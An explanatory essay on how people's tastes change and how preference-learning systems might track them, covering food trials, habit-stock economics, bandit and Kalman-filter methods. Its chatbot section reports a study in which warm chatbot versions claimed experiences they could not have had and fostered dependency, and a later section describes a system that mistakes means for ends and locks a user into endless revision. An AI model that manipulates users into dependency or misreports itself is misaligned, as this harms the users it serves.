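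The diets differed less than the researchers had planned. They wanted the high group to get 40 to 45% of its energy from sweet foods, but by participants' own reports it got 27%, against 14% in the low group. The low group had still cut its share by about 30%, which is proportionally at least as large as the sodium cuts that changed people's taste for salt. The trial's use of ordinary supermarket products probably matters more. People in the low group ate jam less often, but the jam was just as sweet, whereas people on a low-salt diet get used to less salty soup. The trial therefore did not test whether people would adjust to lemonade that became slightly less sweet each week. Liking for the least sweet samples rose in all three groups, perhaps because everyone kept tasting them at the test sessions.

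The nutritionist Marion Nestle (no relation to the food company) featured the trial on her blog as an *Industry-funded study of the week* (2026). Food companies benefit from the conclusion that sweet products do not create a sweet tooth, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who collected and analysed the data did not know who was on which diet, so neither the researchers nor the participants' ratings could easily have favoured one.

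### How far everyday preferences move in three months

The food trials changed people's diets on purpose. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, instead measured how preferences move around ordinary events, because they needed realistic rates of change to test whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food and crowded places to risk and planning, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, then chose and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again.

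The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard. The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average, enough to turn a mild dislike into a strong liking. But the share of events that count depends heavily on the threshold. It is 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two and 6.6% with four.

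Some of this movement must be noise, because people who rate the same thing twice often give different numbers. Suppose each rating has a 5% chance of moving by three points or more at random, independently of the other five. Then two or more of the six will move that much after about 3% of events. That share rises to 11% if the chance is 10%, and to 18% if the chance is 13%. So if about one rating in eight moves by three points or more at random, noise alone could produce the whole result.

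Large moves tended to come together, which counts against this. If the jumps were independent, a qualifying event would have about 2.2 moved ratings on average, but the real average was 2.61. This could be because starting a new job really changed several related preferences at once, or because some participants answered more carelessly than others. The best check would be to compare these events with events that people planned and then cancelled. If ratings moved as much after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trip did not cause the movement. Li and colleagues left cancelled events out of the calculation but recorded them in the data they released.

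The 17.5% is also not a general rate of change in taste, because participants picked the six preferences they thought most likely to be affected. The participants were unusual, too. Nearly all were under 40 and had a university degree, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Young single people may have less settled preferences than most, and people who label data may rate more consistently than others, or may just answer faster.

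### Wanting without liking

All of these studies asked people to rate things, but people do not always pursue what they enjoy most. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to seek it or continue with it. The two usually go together, but he thinks they depend on partly separate brain systems.

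Much of Berridge's evidence comes from rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, as human babies do, so researchers can gauge liking without observing a rat's choices. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the reward circuits of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Mice with a genetic change that gave them extra dopamine pursued a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice did, but their faces showed no extra liking for it.

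Similarly, an animal may avoid a taste that it still likes. Rats that drink a sugar solution and then receive morphine or amphetamine later avoid the solution, although they still react positively to its taste.

A rat's face shows how it responds to a taste, but not necessarily whether it consciously enjoys it. Still, the distinction between wanting and liking helps to explain why people with addictions often crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. It also gives another reason for caution about the coffee drinker. If caffeine has strengthened her desire for coffee, she might order it every day for years after she stopped enjoying it.

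### A chatbot that people enjoyed less and missed more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a split between wanting and liking in people who talked to a chatbot. They altered a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They multiplied the vector by a number between −1 and +1 to make the chatbot colder or warmer. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed emotions, confided in the user and claimed experiences no chatbot could have had. The cold, "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal.

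The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered previous conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

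To measure liking, the researchers had people rate how engaging and how likeable the chatbot was after each conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions. The warm versions lost only about 3 points over the month. People rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this did not change significantly.

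The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Once a week, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Agreement was about 6 points higher for the warm versions. It rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster for warmer chatbots. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. After four weeks, those who had talked to a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

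The researchers then calculated whether each person's liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less show what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. That figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with a cold chatbot, so it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one raised the share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person in 23. The share was about 9 points higher, or one additional person in 11, among people who discussed personal matters with a warm version than among those who discussed politics with a cold one.

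The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell steeply. Liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%. If the two trends were independent, about 28% of people would have shown both, but only 23.0% did, so wanting and liking still tended to move together. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence that they can separate, and the effect there is real but small.

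The measure of wanting has weaknesses too. It was a single question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. A person can be sad that a holiday is ending without feeling compelled to take another. Participants were also paid to come back every day, so the trial could not show who would have returned unprompted.

The researchers included one test of behaviour. At the end, people could either finish immediately or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% chose to say goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, although they were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. A moderately warm version got the most goodbyes and scored highest for engagingness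 and attachment, while the warmest version put some people off.

A month of conversations with a warm chatbot also didn't make people measurably healthier or less lonely than a month with a cold one. Warm versions improved people's mood a little more right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank too. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, when the appeal of warmth is greatest. A reward model fitted to the first session would have assigned warmth 11 points of engagingness, compared with 4 for a model fitted to the twentieth.

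### Days, months and decades

Over a few days, most tastes are stable enough to serve as targets, as long as the system allows for satiation and doesn't treat a single refusal as a lasting change in taste. The main exception is an aversion that forms after illness. Over months, stability depends on the taste. Liking for sweetness hardly changed in the Dutch trial, while the preferred amount of salt in soup fell by half, and the appeal of a friendly chatbot declined in four weeks.

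Evidence on how tastes change over decades comes mostly from people who move, because moving immediately changes the shops around them but not their past. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, compared what American households bought with where they had lived. When people moved between states with different favourite brands, their purchases immediately shifted by about 60% of the gap between the two states' buying patterns, presumably because of local prices, advertising and availability. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to shrink by half.

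Some of that persistence could be mere habit, since few people compare brands of ketchup. But Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, found that people who had moved between Indian states kept favouring the foods of their home state and got fewer calories per rupee than their new neighbours, even in households close to malnutrition. Inattention alone probably doesn't explain a preference that people keep at that cost.

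These migrants kept their tastes when their surroundings changed, which is stronger evidence of stability than a long record of identical choices. Someone may have salted her soup to the same level for thirty years only because the saltiness of her other food never changed. Her preference would look as durable in the data as a migrant's taste for food from home, but a low-salt diet could change it within months.

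## What choices reveal about an acquired taste

Economists tried to explain changes in what people choose long before anyone built a system to learn preferences from choices. Some proposed that tastes do not change, and that an apparent change of taste is an effect of experience.

### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They accepted that people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. But in their account, people enjoy music appreciation, which they produce themselves from time and skill, rather than concert tickets or records as such. Listening builds the skill, a form of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, so later hours of listening produce more appreciation.

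Suppose an hour of Bach gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three. A unit then takes the beginner 60 minutes and the experienced listener 20. A beginner who becomes experienced will consume more appreciation because each unit takes her less time, even if she values each unit exactly as she did before. She will also spend more hours listening only if the shorter time per unit leads her to want more than three times as much appreciation.

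Heroin works the other way round in this theory. Past use reduces the capital, so the same dose produces less euphoria. Someone who insists on nearly the same euphoria must take more, so her use can grow while her euphoria declines. Stigler and Becker thought that responses to price could distinguish the two kinds of addiction. A habit that grows with exposure is probably beneficial, like music, if people cut back sharply when the price rises, and probably harmful if they hardly cut back. This is a weak test for one coffee drinker, since a nurse on night shifts may pay whatever the canteen charges because she has to stay awake.

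Stigler and Becker conceded that there is no direct proof of their thesis that everyone has similar tastes, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The lack of one is a large gap in their theory.

The main objection to Stigler and Becker's theory is that it fits almost any behaviour. According to a commentary in Mises Daily, they define changes in taste out of existence. If a man liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year, most people would say that his tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker can say instead that his vanilla capital has grown, and that it has shrunk if he goes back to chocolate next year. Unless someone can measure vanilla capital separately from his choices, no sequence of choices could count against the theory.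 It makes predictions only when it specifies in advance how the capital depends on something observable, such as how many scoops he has eaten.

### The habit stock and two coffee drinkers

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, tied the capital to past consumption. In their model, a person's enjoyment depends on what she consumes now and on a habit stock, a number that sums past consumption, with older consumption counting less. In its simplest form, the stock follows the rule

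S′ = (1 − δ)S + c

where S is today's stock, c is what she consumes today, S′ is tomorrow's stock and δ is the share of the stock that fades each day. She knows this rule and plans ahead, so she takes into account how today's consumption will affect her later enjoyment.

Suppose half the stock fades each day, so S′ = 0.5S + c, and the enjoyment of a cup of coffee is a + bS. Here a is the enjoyment of a cup after no recent coffee, and b is how much each unit of stock adds. Nora has a = 3 and b = 0, so her enjoyment of every cup is 3. Ruth has a = −1 and b = 2. Each woman drinks one cup a day, which brings her stock to 2 and keeps it there, because half of 2 fades overnight and the day's cup adds 1. Ruth's enjoyment of today's cup is therefore −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, the same as Nora's.

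Their daily orders are identical, and so are their ratings of today's cup. If both stop drinking coffee, their enjoyment of the next cup separates within days:

| Days without coffee | Habit stock | Nora's next cup | Ruth's next cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 3 | −0.97 |

The first few orders after a break distinguish the two women in a way that more months of unbroken orders would not. The break can happen by chance, such as when a coffee machine breaks or someone spends a week in the mountains. A system that learns from order logs should therefore give extra weight to the first few orders after a break.

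Ruth's habit also has a tipping point. Suppose tea is worth 1 to her and she always takes the drink she will enjoy more that day. She prefers coffee when −1 + 2S is above 1, or when S is above 1. If she misses one day, her stock falls to exactly 1 and she is indifferent. If she then drinks coffee, her stock starts to recover. If she drinks tea, it falls further and she stays with tea. Becker and Murphy's model has similar tipping points, where a small deviation can lead to a large cumulative rise in consumption or a rapid fall to abstinence. They use this instability to explain why people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey".

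If Ruth plans ahead, her choices after a break are harder to interpret. Her first cup of coffee after a long break gives her −1, and the next three give her 1, 2 and 2.5. Compared with drinking tea at 1 a day, she is 2 points behind after each of the first two cups but half a point ahead after the fourth. A patient Ruth would therefore go straight back to coffee, and her orders would again look like Nora's. Only her face or her rating of the first cup would show the difference.

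Habit can also raise demand for coffee by making it unpleasant to go without. A drinker might get no pleasure from coffee but feel worse by 1.5 for each unit of stock when she skips it. With a stock of 2, skipping makes her feel worse by 3, so she has as strong a reason to drink today's cup as Nora and Ruth have. She will seem to need coffee badly during the first days of a break but will barely miss it after a week. Detecting this kind of habit therefore requires a break that lasts until the stock has faded.

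Economists usually test the habit model on the sales of a whole population, which can give badly wrong results. Auld and Grootendorst showed in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004) that the standard test makes milk, eggs and oranges look rationally addictive. The test tends to find addiction whenever consumption in one period is closely correlated with consumption in the previous one, whatever the reason. Other economists have since proposed an equation that avoids this result. With it, milk looks like a simple habit, while cigarette sales still fit a model in which smokers plan ahead.

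### Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

The coffee example relied on assumptions about how enjoyment depends on habit and how the women choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The system observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

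It cannot do this, because any reward function fits any behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. Several accounts fit a woman who has coffee every morning:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Coffee more than tea | She picks what she values most |
| Tea more than coffee | She picks what she values least |
| Neither drink | She follows a fixed routine |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | She picks what she values most |

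More data would not help, because the problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, which would include the morning after a long break. Whatever the system does on her behalf, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake according to some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. An account on which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always chooses what she wants least, is about as simple as the sensible account, because it only adds two minus signs. The account on which she values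 nothing and follows a routine is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the routine. A realistic account would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine by less. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, as a conjecture, that realistic accounts are more complex than the implausible ones.

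Routine deserves more attention than the other odd accounts, because people really do act from habit. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, models a person who can process only a limited amount of information and so departs from her default only as far as that limit allows. Her choice probabilities follow a version of the noisy-choice model with an extra factor:

P(c) ∝ d(c) · exp(β · R(c))

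Here d(c) is how often she would take option c by default. At β = 0 she acts purely from habit, and her behaviour contains no information about R. Suppose β = 1 and she has coffee on 90 of 100 mornings and tea on the others. If her default is an even split, coffee must be worth about 2.2 more to her than tea. If her default is 90% coffee, the two drinks are worth the same. If it is 99% coffee, tea is worth 2.4 more, and she would probably be better off without coffee as an option.

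Bhandari shows that people in this model buy less of something as its price rises, after compensation for lost purchasing power, even if R is arbitrary. A woman who buys less coffee when its price rises has therefore not shown that she enjoys it, though economists often treat such orderly responses to prices as a sign of rational choice.

To get further, a system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable choice, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People must use them too, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One helpful assumption is that people choose what they like more often than chance when the choice is easy and they know the options. This rules out the woman who values tea and always avoids it. Another is that a person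 chooses in roughly the same way across similar situations. Under this assumption, if she stops drinking coffee on days when it is decaf, the reason is what she values and not a sudden change in how she decides. To tell Nora and Ruth apart by their orders after a break, a system also has to assume something about how far ahead they plan.

Ratings also require an assumption, because giving a rating is a behaviour. A system that treats a rating of the first sip as evidence of pleasure assumes that people report their pleasure fairly honestly. This seems safer than assuming that they always order what they enjoy most. Asking people to identify their own mistakes is less reliable because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as question order.

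Looking inside the person could help show what a choice was meant to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. Her call fits two opposite aims. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, have concluded from his manner that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate who would win, but one would still need to know what each part of the program represents. For taste, the closest equivalent may be Berridge's work on rats' brains and facial reactions, which depends on the assumption that licking the lips indicates liking.

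Researchers can also start from known preferences. Li and colleagues note that the same conversation history can fit several sequences of preferences, so for their benchmark they invented users, decided what each one preferred and when that changed, and generated the conversations from those decisions. Researchers can then check a system's answers, but the benchmark does not show which assumptions about real people are correct.

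### Helping someone who is still finding out what she likes

Someone new to coffee may make poor choices because she has not tried enough drinks, and a system could use the pattern in these mistakes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study such mistakes with a variant of the bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts by playing them. In their version, a person asks for an option each round, and a robot decides whether to give her that option or another. She experiences the result and learns from it, while the robot sees only what she asks for. The aim is to minimise regret, the total reward she misses by not getting the best option every round.

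Suppose a woman is trying the drinks at a new café, and a robot gives her whichever drink she has asked for most often. This works if she already knows what she likes and only slips now and then. It can fail if she is still learning and always asks for whatever has been best so far. If her first flat white has burnt milk, she may switch to tea and never ask for a flat white again. The robot then treats her repeated requests for tea as confirmation that tea is best. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, in which case the regret keeps growing.

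They also prove that a suitable robot can avoid it if she asks most often for the drink with the best average so far. The robot occasionally gives her every drink again, at a falling rate that never reaches zero, and otherwise gives her the drink she has requested most. The repeat tastings correct her unlucky first impressions, and the share of inferior drinks falls toward zero.

That condition is sufficient, but it does not guarantee that the robot will find the best drink quickly. To find it quickly, the robot needs her requests to carry enough information about which drink is best. Chan and colleagues show that if there are N equally likely candidates and the robot may err with probability at most f, the requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits. For four drinks and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. No robot can achieve that error rate if she asks for drinks at random, because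 her requests then carry no information about which is best.

A person who chooses worse alone can therefore be easier to help. Someone who orders the same drink again after a good cup and switches at random after a bad one does poorly alone, because she abandons even her favourite drink after one bad cup. But if every cup is either good or bad, a robot that knows her strategy can tell from each order whether she liked the previous cup, so it can choose as well as if it had tasted the drinks itself. A more sensible drinker who keeps ordering a generally good drink after one bad cup reveals less about that cup.

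In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, help from a robot raised this simple drinker's total by 3.75 good cups. Her regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy achieved without help. A more sophisticated learner, who chose each option with a probability equal to her belief that it was the best, gained only 0.60 good cups. Across the strategies Chan and colleagues tested, regret with help was lower when early choices carried more information about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

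The robot also needs a roughly correct idea of how the person learns. When it assumed that she already knew her tastes, it made matters worse for four of the five learning strategies, and the simple drinker ended up about two good cups worse off than she would have been alone. In a separate test, a system that made this assumption often had a worse estimate of the person's tastes after watching five choices than before watching any.

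All these people were simulated, and each option had a fixed chance of being good. The results apply to someone like Nora, who might not yet know that she likes coffee but will enjoy it just as much however often she drinks it. Chan and colleagues did not study cases like Ruth's. If the robot repeatedly gave her coffee so that she could form an accurate opinion of it, her habit stock would rise and she would come to like it.

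### Means recorded as ends

A student who hates the taste of coffee may drink it before every exam. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens when a system mistakes such a means for something a person values in itself. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

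The mistake can come from the method Christiano and colleagues used with video clips, which assumes that people judge a clip only by the total reward in it. But people may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. They might prefer a clip in which someone drinks bitter coffee and opens a textbook because they expect her to pass the exam. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps that together link all the situations, the learned reward for each situation equals its whole expected future value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the system learns a mixture of immediate reward and future value.

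Suppose the taste of coffee is worth −1 to the student and the taste of tea is worth 1, but coffee also keeps her awake, which is worth 4. She chooses coffee because it is worth 3 in total and tea is worth 1. A system that treats this as a choice about taste will conclude that she likes the taste of coffee 2 points more than that of tea, when she actually likes it 2 points less. This mistake does no harm if the system only repeats her usual order, but it matters in new circumstances. For example, the system might give her decaf, which has the taste she dislikes and doesn't keep her awake.

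Small errors of this kind can have large effects. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three situations, which might be ordinary life (worth 0 a day), a day of revision on bitter coffee (−1) and passing an exam (20). Suppose an opportunity to revise arises on 1 ordinary day in 100, and the exam follows revision and leads back to ordinary life. Pursuing exams then takes 102 days per cycle and yields 19, or about 0.19 a day. If the system has wrongly recorded revision as worth +1, it will calculate that keeping her revising forever yields 1 a day, while sitting the exams yields only 0.21. It will therefore choose endless revision, which really gives her −1 a day, the worst possible result in the example.

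Situations this extreme are probably rare, and Marklund and colleagues have not yet proved a general result for more complicated ones. They identify two conditions that make the error dangerous. The thing a person really wants must be hard to reach often, and an unpleasant step towards it must be easy to repeat. Coffee before an exam meets both conditions better than coffee at breakfast.

The experiments with caffeine and chocolate suggest that people can also come to enjoy for its own sake something they first chose as a means to an end. Suppose a system records in the student's first year that she likes the taste of coffee, when she drinks it only to stay awake. If she comes to enjoy the flavour, that record may be correct by her third year, even though she has placed the same order throughout. To detect the change, the system would need data on what she chooses when she has no reason to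 stay awake.

### Temporary payments and self-imposed limits

Temporarily changing people's incentives can reveal what their ordinary behaviour doesn't. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment on smartphone use, paying some people to use social media less for a limited period. These people used it less while the payments lasted and also after they ended. If yesterday's use had no effect on today's, as with Nora's coffee, they should have returned to their old level as soon as the payments stopped. The persistence suggests that their habit stock had fallen and needed time to rebuild.

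A change in habit may explain only part of the effect. People who spend less time on social media for a few weeks may also discover that they prefer their evenings without it, even though their tastes haven't changed. Both explanations imply that the earlier hours of scrolling were a poor guide to how much people would enjoy the alternatives.

The experiment also let some people set limits on their own future screen time, and these limits reduced their use substantially. In Becker and Murphy's model, people have no reason to restrict themselves, because they already account for the consequences of every choice. Demand for limits suggests that people expect to use their phones more than they now want to. Allcott and colleagues found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their problems with self-control.

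In "Digital Addiction", Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on the assumption that a person setting a limit on Monday is a better judge of what she wants than she is while scrolling on Thursday night. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It seems reasonable for most people, but phone records alone could not have established it.

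### Expecting future tastes to resemble present ones

Since choices are ambiguous, a system might simply ask people what they will enjoy later. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe a systematic error in such predictions. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far they will move. A hungry shopper, for example, buys too much food for a week in which she will mostly not be hungry. In its simplest form, the model is

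predicted enjoyment = (1 − α) × actual future enjoyment + α × enjoyment in today's state

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the bias. At α = 0 people predict correctly, and at α = 1 they assume that their tastes will not change.

Suppose Ruth has had no coffee for a month and α = 0.5. Her enjoyment of a cup would be −1 today but would soon rise to nearly 3 if she started drinking coffee daily again, so she predicts about 1. While she has the habit, the bias works in the other direction. Her enjoyment of her first cup after a long break would be −1, but she predicts 1 because she finds it hard to imagine disliking something she enjoys so much now.

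Projection bias also changes what Ruth does after a break. If she is patient and predicts correctly, she goes back to coffee, because she will be ahead of the tea drinker by the fourth cup. With projection bias of α = 0.5, she instead expects the first four cups to give her −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Her predictions approach 1 but never exceed it, so coffee never seems better than tea and she does not restart. Someone watching her order tea might conclude that she cares only about today's drink, but she is planning ahead with mistaken forecasts.

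Li and colleagues collected data that could help measure this bias in everyday preferences. At each survey, participants predicted how they would rate the same 52 preferences at every later survey, so researchers can compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Predicted changes that are consistently in the right direction but too small would fit projection bias, although people may also underestimate changes because they could not foresee the events that caused them.

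Ruth's rating of the fifth cup would be better evidence than her forecast, since by then she would enjoy coffee at 2.75. But getting that rating would mean persuading her to drink four cups she does not expect to be worth it, and drinking them would rebuild her habit.

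## Methods that follow a taste as it changes

A system that orders a woman's coffee for ten years needs some way to track changes in her taste. The simplest methods give recent choices more weight than old ones. Others estimate a taste that changes between observations, or model how enjoyment falls with repetition and recovers after a break. Each method assumes something about how tastes change, and it goes wrong when her taste changes in some other way.

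### Giving recent choices more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from the Bradley–Terry model and let the reward depend on the time t:

P(A over B at time t) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A, t) − R(B, t)))]

If rewards could change without limit, old choices would reveal nothing about today's taste. Son and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how far the rewards move in total. They then look for the current reward function that minimises

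the sum over all comparisons of −γ^k · log P(the choice the person made)

where k is how many weeks older a comparison is than the newest ones, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every comparison counts equally, as in the static model. At γ = 0.9, a comparison 10 weeks old counts for 0.35 and one 20 weeks old for 0.12.

Suppose a woman chose coffee over tea on 10% of mornings for 32 weeks and has chosen it on 90% of mornings in the 20 weeks since. If all 52 weeks count equally, coffee's share is 41%, and the system estimates that tea is ahead by 0.4 in log-odds. With a discount factor of 0.9 a week, coffee's weighted share is 81%, which puts coffee ahead by 1.4. Her recent choices alone imply a lead of 2.2, so the discounted estimate still lags behind her current taste, but it favours the right drink.

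The drawback is that the system discards evidence. With this discount, its estimate of a taste that hasn't changed is about as noisy as one from 19 equally weighted weeks, even if it has ten years of orders. The estimate also shifts too much with passing moods. If our coffee drinker catches a cold and has only tea for two weeks, those weeks carry 19% of the total weight, and coffee's estimated lead falls from 2.2 to 1.0. With a discount of 0.5 a week, they carry 75%, and the estimate favors tea.

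Son and colleagues divide the error in the same way. Learning error comes from having too little data, and tracking error comes from using data about tastes the person no longer has. A lower γ reduces tracking error and increases learning error. The value they use in their proof is

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

where B is the limit on total movement, d is the number of features that describe the options and T is the number of time steps. By this formula, if 0.9 suits one person, 0.8 suits someone whose tastes move four times as far in the same period. But the system has to know B in advance, and it is hard to see how it could for a particular person. More data also helps less than usual. Halving the guaranteed limit on the error takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas it takes four times as many under standard methods that assume fixed rewards.

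To test the method, Son and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 with direct preference optimisation, which fits the model to comparisons without first training a separate reward model. They simulated drift, for example by having one reward model label the early comparisons and a different one label the later ones. When most of the labels changed late in the record, discounting predicted the current preferences up to 20 points more accurately than equal weighting did. It did about as well as equal weighting when nothing changed. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. Because the drift was simulated, these experiments can't show how often the method would treat a person's passing mood as a new taste.

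Discounting all old evidence at the same rate also discards evidence about tastes that haven't changed. Someone who gives up sugar in her coffee probably still wants it hot. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets selectively. It records how much evidence it has about each feature of the options. When a user's rating differs from its prediction by more than its recent average error for that user, it becomes less certain about the features of the option just rated and experiments more with them. Its confidence about everything else stays the same. The researchers tested it on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models, after artificially changing some people's preferences. Selective forgetting beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. However, the system became less certain after about 40% of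 interactions, which suggests that prediction errors often trigger forgetting even when tastes haven't changed.

### Estimating a taste that moves

Engineers use the Kalman filter to follow a moving object from noisy measurements. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (2011) applies it to recommendation by treating a user's tastes as the moving object and her ratings as the measurements. In the simplest case, her liking for coffee is a single number x that changes a little each week:

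x′ = x + drift

rating = x + noise

The system never observes x. It keeps an estimate m and a variance U, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. After each rating it makes the update

m ← m + g(rating − m), with g = U / (U + N)

where N is the variance of the noise in her ratings. This has the same form as the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V), except that the system calculates the learning rate from its own uncertainty. Each rating shrinks U to (1 − g)U, and U then grows again as time passes. In *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015), it grows in proportion to the time since the last observation.

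Suppose N = 1 and U grows by 0.1 a week. If she rates her coffee every week, g settles at 0.27, so each rating closes 27% of the gap between the estimate and the rating. This is equivalent to multiplying the weight of old ratings by 0.73 each week. If 20 weeks then pass before her next rating, U grows from 0.27 to 2.27, and that rating closes 69% of the gap. The system therefore relies heavily on the first rating after a long break, when it could learn most about someone like Ruth.

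Recommenders used in practice describe each person with many numbers, such as how much they like bitterness and sweetness, so a high rating for espresso can also raise their predicted rating for dark chocolate.

The drift in this model has no direction, so its best forecast of her taste next year is her taste today. Someone with complete projection bias would make the same forecast. But three weeks into a low-salt diet, a person's taste is changing in a fairly predictable direction. *LATTE* (2026) tries to use such patterns by forecasting how a user's preferences will change relative to those of similar users and giving the forecast to a language model as an extra input.

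The filter also requires an estimate of how much of the variation in her ratings is drift and how much is noise. If the estimate of drift is too high, the filter treats passing moods as changes in taste, and if it is too low, the filter responds too slowly when her taste does change.

### Modelling satiation and recovery

A person can get tired of a song without losing her taste for it. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this with a satiation level s for each item:

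s′ = ρ(s + u)

enjoyment = b − λs

Here u is 1 if she has just had the item and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step. The parameter b is her enjoyment of the item when it is fresh, and λ is how strongly satiation reduces that enjoyment. In the full model, s also varies at random. The formula closely resembles the one for the habit stock, but past consumption lowers enjoyment.

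Suppose b = 5, λ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. If her favourite song plays four times in a row, she enjoys it at 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.25, and with more repeats her enjoyment approaches 3. After three other songs, her enjoyment is back to at least 4.75. A system that only weighted recent ratings more heavily might treat the drop as a change in taste and stop playing the song, even though her taste, b, never changes in this model.

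The model also shows why a system should sometimes hold back her favourite. Suppose she enjoys a second song at 3 however often it plays. A system that always plays the song she would enjoy more at that moment will repeat the favourite forever, because her enjoyment of it never falls all the way to 3, and her average enjoyment will sink towards 3. If the system alternates the two songs, she enjoys the favourite at about 4.33 each time, and her average is about 3.67.

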